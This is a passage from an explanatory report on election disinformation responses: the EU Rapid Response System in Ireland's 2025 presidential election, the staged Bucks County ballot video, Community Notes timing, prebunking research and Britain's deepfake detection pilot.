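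Little has changed since the election. Godfrey said in November 2025 that the media regulator was still evaluating the platforms' conduct and would report to the European Commission, but no published result or penalty is known. Hungary's regulator, NMHH, published a report of this kind after the country's 2026 election. The new recommendations in Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Post Electoral Event Review* (2026) concern matters such as polling stations and spoiled ballots, not online content. In June 2026, Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) said its powers over online disinformation were still not in force. A month later, ODIHR urged the government to bring them into force in a form compatible with EU law.

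### How the Rapid Response System works

The Rapid Response System is a voluntary European channel for fact-checkers and researchers to report election content to platforms for priority review. Companies and civil society groups that have signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation set it up for a few weeks around each election. They first used it for the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The European Commission chairs the group that runs the code and hosts the meetings.

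Meta, Google (for YouTube), TikTok, and Microsoft (for LinkedIn) took part in Ireland. X did not, because it had left the code in 2023. Meta and TikTok gave EDMO Ireland access to reporting tools, while YouTube and LinkedIn named people to contact. EDMO Ireland could report only material that seemed to break a platform's own rules. The platforms had promised to review reports quickly but could reject them.

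The system is separate from the Electoral Commission's channels, which O'Leary's staff used on the night of 21 October. Someone also reported the fake bulletins to YouTube before it closed the YouTube channel, and EDMO Ireland discusses that closure in its results.

### What happened to 177 reports

*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, August 2026), published for EDMO Ireland, covers 177 reported posts and accounts between 24 September and 4 November 2025. Platforms acted on 87 of them (49%). Actions included removing posts, reducing their visibility, adding labels and banning accounts.

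| Type of content | Reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| Illegal content, mainly photographs of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |

The overall rate of 49% overstates how effective the system was against deception. In Ireland it is illegal to share a picture of a marked ballot before the polls close, and the platforms removed or blocked all 49 posts reported on that ground. Most came from people protesting by spoiling their votes, so these posts were not deceptive. Platforms acted on 38 of the other 128 reports, or 30%.

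Leaving out the ballot photographs also changes the ranking of the platforms. Instagram had the highest overall rate, but it acted on only two of the other 17 reports it received.

| Platform | Reported | Acted on | Rate | Rate without illegal content | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 37 | 22 | 59% | 12% | 8 hours (Meta) |
| TikTok | 50 | 27 | 54% | 47% | 6 hours |
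| YouTube | 29 | 14 | 48% | 46% | Not given |
| Facebook | 54 | 24 | 44% | 9% | 8 hours (Meta) |
| LinkedIn | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% | About 20 hours |

A response could be a refusal, since LinkedIn has an average response time even though it took no action. Most reports received an answer within 24 hours, but many of the reported items stayed up for days. If EDMO Ireland had reported a post the moment it appeared and Meta had removed it eight hours later, the removal would have prevented only about 4% of the post's views on Facebook, compared with about 76% on Instagram, where posts spread more slowly.

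YouTube acted on eight of nine reports of AI-generated content, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok on five of ten. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of their seven. Meta told the researchers that it does not allow AI-generated impersonations of real people, yet it left up four reported items with AI-generated images of real people. YouTube's labels do not appear on downloaded copies.

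### Why platforms left most false claims up

The platforms' election rules mostly cover false claims about where to vote, who can vote and whether people can take part. Much of what EDMO Ireland reported as disinformation concerned other matters, such as whether the nomination process was lawful. YouTube found no breach in the 13 items it received. Nine came from accounts that earned advertising money on YouTube, and some of the videos called the election rigged.

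Five posts reported to TikTok falsely claimed that the government had banned candidates from running. TikTok removed one, left the other four up, and could not explain the difference. Its refusal to remove the four is easier to defend than some other refusals, because the claim exaggerated a real complaint. Several people told ODIHR that the large parties had used party discipline to keep independents from getting nominated. A French court would probably have refused to order the removal of such an exaggeration.

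Meta had less excuse for how it handled an invented quotation from a High Court judge that cast doubt on the nomination process. EDMO Ireland reported six versions and attached a fact-check by The Journal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland. Meta left all six up and said only that they did not break its rules. A label linking to the fact-check would have informed readers without removing the posts.

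### Limits of the study

The researchers looked for posts that seemed to break the rules and could not see inside closed groups, so the 177 items are not a random sample. Because the researchers decided for themselves which posts to report, a refusal can mean that a platform ignored its own rule or that it reasonably disagreed with EDMO Ireland.

The sample also leaves out some of the most urgent cases, because people who found serious or time-sensitive material often reported it to the platform directly. The withdrawal video on Facebook is apparently one of these, since Meta removed it but the study records no action by Facebook on any AI-generated content or election disinformation.

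The study gives its total as both 174 and 177, and its starting date as both 24 and 29 September. These inconsistencies are too small to affect the main findings.

X's absence is more serious because the withdrawal video stayed up there. A separate investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Hope and Courage Collective, an Irish campaign group, found 172 instances of false claims across X, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube in the six weeks before the vote, according to RTÉ's *Investigation finds 172 false claim instances during Presidential Election*. That figure doesn't measure how X responds to reports.

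### Other European elections

Researchers who used the system elsewhere in 2026 had similar complaints. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a report to TikTok about a network of 105 accounts that seemed to be working together in Hungary, which voted in April. TikTok quickly closed the case, finding no violations and giving no reasons, so the researchers could not tell whether it had investigated properly. Alliance4Europe also concluded that platforms dealt with individual posts but missed patterns across many accounts. In Ireland, for example, "RTÉ News AI" posted several fakes before Meta removed it.

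In Bulgaria, BROD's *Vulnerabilities in information resilience during election campaigns on social media* found that content that broke Facebook's and TikTok's rules circulated freely until someone reported it and cited the rule. In Cyprus, MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* found gaps between the platforms' policies and their enforcement, including in when they intervened. Malta held a snap election, and the local researchers had to join at short notice (MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System during Malta's 2026 general elections*). The Hungarian and Cypriot studies mainly examined political advertising, so their results cannot be compared directly with the Irish percentages.

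The system has also faced the opposite criticism, that it removes too much. The day before Hungary voted, the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published a letter calling the system a tool for censoring supporters of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* answered that the platforms always decide what to remove. The Irish figures support this, since platforms rejected 85% of the reports about disinformation.

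However, the critics have a fair point that companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, since the European Commission hosts the meetings and can fine the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. The person who posted the material has no part in the process. They can challenge a removal afterwards through an independent dispute body, but the decision may come after the vote. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, had issued 50 decisions related to Ireland by August 2025, mostly about suspended or restricted accounts.

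### When a voluntary report is enough

The withdrawal video was an unusually easy case for Meta and YouTube. It copied a broadcaster's name and presenters, so both companies could remove it for impersonation without judging a political claim. Anyone could check that Connolly was still a candidate, and the request to Meta came from a public authority. Nobody had to identify the poster or persuade a judge. Even so, Facebook apparently took all night to remove the video, and X labelled it instead of removing it.

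Two companies are known to have removed the video in Ireland, although no order required them to. In the similar Buenos Aires case, a removal order was issued, but it is not known whether X obeyed it. An order is more useful against a company that does not want to cooperate, such as X in Ireland.

Voluntary reporting achieves much less when a post is false but does not clearly break a platform's rules, as with the invented quotation from the judge. A fabricated private conversation like the Slovak clip would be even harder to address, because the platform would first have to decide that it was fake.

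### Connolly's victory and the question of harm

Connolly won decisively, with a majority of first-preference votes. The Irish Times had published a poll the week before the video appeared that showed her leading by 38% to 20%. About 3.6 million people were registered to vote, so 30,000 views would equal less than 1% of the electorate even if each came from a different Irish voter. The video almost certainly did not change who won, and it probably would not have done so even if Meta had left it up.

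Although she won, the video may have led some viewers to believe that the election was cancelled and stay at home. No known study has measured how many did. Her lead was so large that she could have won even after a much slower response, so her victory does not show that the response was fast enough. In a close race, the same ten-hour delay could have mattered more.

### Timeline of the Irish case

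| Event | Ireland, 2025 |
|---|---|
| First post | 21 October, late evening; exact time not known |
| Report to Meta | 21 October, between 22:30 and midnight, by the Electoral Commission |
| Public denial | 22 October, afternoon, by Connolly |
| Complaint | 22 October, by Connolly's campaign to the Electoral Commission; exact time not known |
| Order | None |
| Removal from Facebook | 22 October, almost 12 hours after the first post, according to The Irish Times |
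| Removal from YouTube | 22 October; still online that morning |
| Removal from X | Not removed; labelled as manipulated media |
| Polls open | 24 October, 07:00 |

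## The fake ballot video in Bucks County and public correction

On the afternoon of 24 October 2024, 12 days before the US presidential election, a video on X appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump. County election officials called it fake within about two and a half hours, and federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day. Bucks County could publish its denial without anyone else's cooperation, whereas Irish officials had to wait for Meta to act on the fake news bulletin about Catherine Connolly.

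The video was staged, not AI-generated. It showed an actor's hands opening envelopes, tearing up ballots marked for Trump while a voice cursed him, and setting aside those marked for Kamala Harris. The case is still relevant to deepfakes because officials exposed the video by comparing the envelopes with their own, a check that works however the footage was made. AI-detection software would not have helped, since the camera had recorded a real scene.

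### The afternoon of 24 October

The accounts that launched the video all posted it at around 15:00, according to *US intelligence assesses Russian operatives behind fake video* (Perez, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2024). Residents began complaining to the authorities, and the police chief of Yardley, a town in the county, phoned the district attorney, Jennifer Schorn. She was in a pretrial conference and found the messages when she came out.

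The county replied within three hours, according to the Associated Press's *A staged video claimed to show someone destroying ballots*. An archive of X's Community Notes shows that the county's statement was out by 17:28, when a user proposed a note linking to it (Birdwatch, 2024).

Bucks County's *Board of Elections Issues Bipartisan Statement on Fake Ballot Video* (2024) said that the envelope and other materials were "clearly not authentic". The envelopes in the video were glossy rather than matte, were the wrong shade of green, and lacked voters' return addresses. Pennsylvania law bars officials from opening postal ballots before 07:00 on election day, and until then the county keeps them sealed in a room under constant video surveillance.

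The deleted post that spread the video on X had drawn more than 580,000 views, according to VERIFY's *Viral video appearing to show a poll worker destroying ballots in Pennsylvania* (2024). How many came before the denial is unknown. If the post followed the timing that Pfeffer and colleagues measured for tweets, between 28% and 40% of its first-day views would have come after 17:28, depending on the decay curve. Although the denial was quick, most of the people who saw the post that day had probably already seen it by then.

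After the denial, the user who had popularised the video deleted the post and shared other people's posts calling it fake. Copies remained online, and Payne (2024), in *Video Claiming To Show Destruction Of Trump Mail-In Ballots In Bucks County*, found one on X the following afternoon.

People do not always withdraw a claim after it is denied. On 22 October Cliff Maloney, who ran a pro-Trump canvassing group, posted that nobody lived at a Pennsylvania address with 53 registered voters. The address was a monastery, and the nuns who lived there publicly contradicted him two days later. The post stayed up, according to CyberScoop's *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024).

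### Why the answer came so quickly

The county could show the video was fake without identifying its maker or waiting for a forensic report, because its staff knew what their envelopes looked like and when the law allowed anyone to open them. The Buenos Aires tribunal had the same advantage when it checked its own files.

Officials also did not need a judge's permission to correct the video publicly. A court order against it would have raised the problem of prior restraint, but a government can contradict a speaker without silencing anyone. If the county had been wrong, others could still have examined the video.

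American election offices had spent the years since 2020 rehearsing emergencies and agreeing on procedures with law enforcement. Bucks County reported the video to the district attorney, the state attorney general, the state's election department and the FBI on the day it appeared. Schorn said the FBI took up the investigation immediately.

The county's Republican committee joined the public correction, although the video purported to show a crime against its candidate. Its chair, Patricia Poprik, told CNN that she had received many calls and messages, including from outside Pennsylvania. Many Republicans already distrusted postal voting, so a statement from the party could reassure people who might not have believed the county.

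### The federal attribution

In a joint statement on 25 October, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged that "Russian actors manufactured and amplified" the video, based on intelligence and on earlier Russian operations (ODNI, 2024). Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, had already linked the video to a Russian network known as Storm-1516. He recognised the account that first posted it on X, according to Michigan Public's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024).

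The county told voters that the video was false before the agencies identified who was behind it. Tracing a foreign operation usually takes longer than checking an envelope, and waiting for the agencies would have delayed the county's answer by a day.

On 1 November, four days before the election, the three agencies issued another statement attributing a video to Russia. In the video, people claiming to be from Haiti said they were voting illegally in several Georgia counties (ODNI, 2024).

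### What became of the federal agencies' role

By the 2026 midterms, the government had dismantled much of this capacity. Early in Trump's second term, the FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared information with state and local officials, according to the Brennan Center. By August 2025, ODNI had cut more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, and that month it announced that it would also scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center. CISA lost about a third of its employees, PBS reported. The 2026 intelligence assessment of worldwide threats was the first annual assessment in nearly a decade not to mention foreign threats to elections, according to Defense One (2026).

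The Record reported that Republicans who supported scaling back the centre argued that its work suppressed conservatives' free speech. That objection is stronger against officials who press platforms to remove posts than against a public attribution, which removes nothing. CNN (2026) pointed out that Trump's first administration had set up several of the programmes that his second one cut.

Some cooperation survived. State officials joined a CISA security call 85 days before the midterms, and ODNI appointed people to coordinate its response to election threats. In October, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees reported better access to information under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). But DiMolfetta also reported that cooperation with states and companies was weakening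 (2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

Better briefings for Congress do not necessarily inform voters. Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that the two Democrats had seen a classified assessment of Russian activity but could describe it to reporters only in general terms. There is no known joint federal statement from the 2026 campaign attributing a particular fake.

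### How people answered fakes in the 2026 midterms

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, a new X account with few followers posted two videos making a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. Researchers concluded that Storm-1516 was responsible and had probably used AI. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), fifteen suspected bots shared the post immediately, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. One of the two videos reached roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

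By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large accounts, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. This was faster than most removals, but the video already had hundreds of thousands of views. The best time to act was probably the 12 hours before the large accounts posted the video. A public alert then might have reached journalists, and perhaps the large accounts' followers, before the video did.

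In 2026, university researchers and private companies did the public attribution that federal agencies had done in 2024. They can recognise a network's accounts and style, but they lack the government's classified intelligence and direct contact with county officials. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about fake videos aimed at Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). X had removed the first posts, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

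Those videos were also harder to refute than the one in Bucks County. One attributed invented claims to Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's. Akbik called them "completely made up", but viewers could not check her denial as easily as they could check the colour of the envelopes in the Bucks County video.

Federal officials could still answer false claims about their own actions. On election day, 3 November, a post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent Democratic ballots in Houston, and users shared it nearly 10,000 times. The FBI told an American reporter that it had conducted no such raid. According to *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻, the pictures showed a vehicle from the FBI's Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco. The time of the FBI's denial is unknown.

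A flat denial works less well when a rumour starts from a real event. On the same day, a ballot scanner malfunctioned in Westchester County, New York, and people online wrongly blamed Democrats, according to the Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Officials had to explain what had gone wrong, which takes longer than a denial and is easier to dispute.

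### How fast Community Notes appear

Community Notes on X put a correction beneath the false post. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. X shows a note to everyone only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful, which guards against partisan notes but takes time.

In Bucks County, volunteers were nearly as fast as officials. Two posts that attracted notes appeared on X at 15:35 and 16:18, according to their identifiers. A volunteer proposed the same note on both, 118 minutes after the first post and 70 minutes after the second. Other users began rating the note on the second post about a minute later. The note cited the county's statement and Scott Presler, a pro-Trump activist who had also called the video fake. It is not known whether or when X showed the note to everyone.

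Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, used about 285,000 notes to compare how posts spread before and after a note became visible. A visible note cut further retweets by almost half and made users 80% more likely to delete their posts. But notes typically appeared about 15 hours after the post, too late to reduce its total spread by much.

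Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed about 40,000 posts with proposed notes and estimated how each post with a visible note would have spread without it. Reposts fell by 46% after the note appeared, but by only a little over 10% over the post's whole lifetime.

Timing accounts for most of that gap. If reposts follow Pfeffer and colleagues' logarithmic curve for views, a note that halves later reposts would prevent about a quarter of the first day's reposts when it appears after 70 minutes, but only about 4% when it appears after 15 hours. X has since tried to speed up its scoring, so current delays may be shorter.

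Many notes never appear. In *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. It reported that on 209 of the posts, or 74%, X had not shown the notes to all users. Where notes did appear, the posts had 13 times as many views as the notes. The group chose the posts itself, so the 74% may not hold for election posts in general. Voters tend to disagree most about election claims, which may make it harder for notes on those claims to win the cross-party support they need.

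### Corrections from credible sources and warnings in advance

Experiments support the idea that the Republican committee's statement was especially valuable. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested ways of refuting the false rumour that President Obama's health law would create "death panels". A refutation worked best when it came from a Republican politician, whose party stood to gain from the rumour.

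*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments, two in the United States and one in Brazil, that tested two ways to counter claims of election fraud on several thousand people. Some participants read statements from credible sources, meaning people who had vouched for an election against their own side's interest. Others read about the measures that protect the vote. This is a form of prebunking, which means giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim. Both approaches increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud.

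The third experiment tested the prebunking message's facts with and without its explicit warning that false claims were coming. The facts worked at least as well without the warning. This is a reason for election offices to publish how they store and count ballots rather than warn voters to expect false claims.

Prebunking can also target particular rumours. In *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) studied 4,293 registered American voters and gave some of them articles rebutting common election rumours, written with the help of a language model. Belief in those rumours fell among supporters of both parties, and the effect lasted at least a week. An election office could prepare such articles months before a vote, when it isn't under time pressure.

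General warnings about deepfakes are riskier than corrections of specific fakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warned participants became no better at spotting manipulated political videos and more likely to think that videos were fake, including real ones.

These experiments do not show how many voters would see such a message during a campaign. Prebunking also works best against predictable lies. An election office can explain in September how it stores ballots, but it cannot prepare voters for an invented conversation before anyone knows the subject.

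### Britain's deepfake detection pilot

The UK's Electoral Commission tried to speed up detection, the first stage of a response. In early 2026 it worked with the Home Office on a pilot of deepfake detection software for that May's Scottish and Welsh elections. If the software found a likely fake, staff planned to contact the police and the candidate and inform the public. The Commission cannot order a platform to remove anything, so the pilot was mainly a way to issue warnings faster.

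No published results are known, including how many fakes the software found, how often it was wrong or how long staff took to respond. If staff screen large numbers of posts and few are fake, even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are deepfakes, and the software classifies 95% of both fakes and genuine videos correctly. It would flag 95 deepfakes but also 495 genuine videos, so only about 16% of its alerts would be right. Staff would still have to check each alert before commenting publicly.

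### Who sees the denial

An election office that denies an obscure fake may give it more publicity than its author could, reaching people who would otherwise have missed it. Berinsky also found that repeating a rumour, even to refute it, could strengthen it.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports later, more reassuring evidence from three experiments with 1,718 participants. A week after first learning of a false claim from its correction, people believed it no more than those who had never heard of it. The corrections in the experiments were clear and complete, but a voter may see only a headline that repeats the accusation. Waiting to correct a post is therefore reasonable when it has a few dozen views, but hard to justify once a large account has shared it.

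The larger problem is usually that too few people see the denial. The county could publish its statement immediately but could not send it to everyone who had watched the video. Nobody has measured how many of those viewers saw the correction. The user who had spread the video did more than most by sharing corrections with the same followers, and the Republican committee reached voters who might have ignored the county.

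### The liar's dividend

If officials and journalists often expose fakes, a politician caught in a genuine recording can more plausibly claim it is fake. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched real politicians' scandals, and some then saw the politician's denial. When participants had read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. The denial made little difference when they had watched a video.

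The result for video is encouraging but may not last. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became cheap and common, and people now have better reasons to doubt what they see. The experiments also did not test audio alone, which is easier to fake and gives listeners less to check.

Bucks County's denial was unlikely to help liars because it gave reasons that anyone could check. The county's website already showed pictures of its real envelopes. Schorn, however, would not explain how her office had reached its conclusion, in case future forgers learned from it. That caution is understandable, but when an official says only "this is fake," the public has to take it on trust, just as it would if a politician were lying about a genuine recording.

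### Timeline of the Bucks County and 2026 Senate cases

| Event | Bucks County, 2024 | Senate candidate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First post | 24 October, about 15:00 | 20 October; exact hour not known |
| Complaint | 24 October, afternoon, by residents and Yardley's police chief | Not known |
| Public denial | 24 October, by 17:28, from the county | Not known |
| Order | None | None known |
| Removal | Main post deleted by its author after the denial; copies still online on 25 October | First account suspended by late 21 October |
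| Federal attribution | 25 October | None known; researchers attributed it to Storm-1516 by 23 October |
| Polling | 5 November | 3 November |
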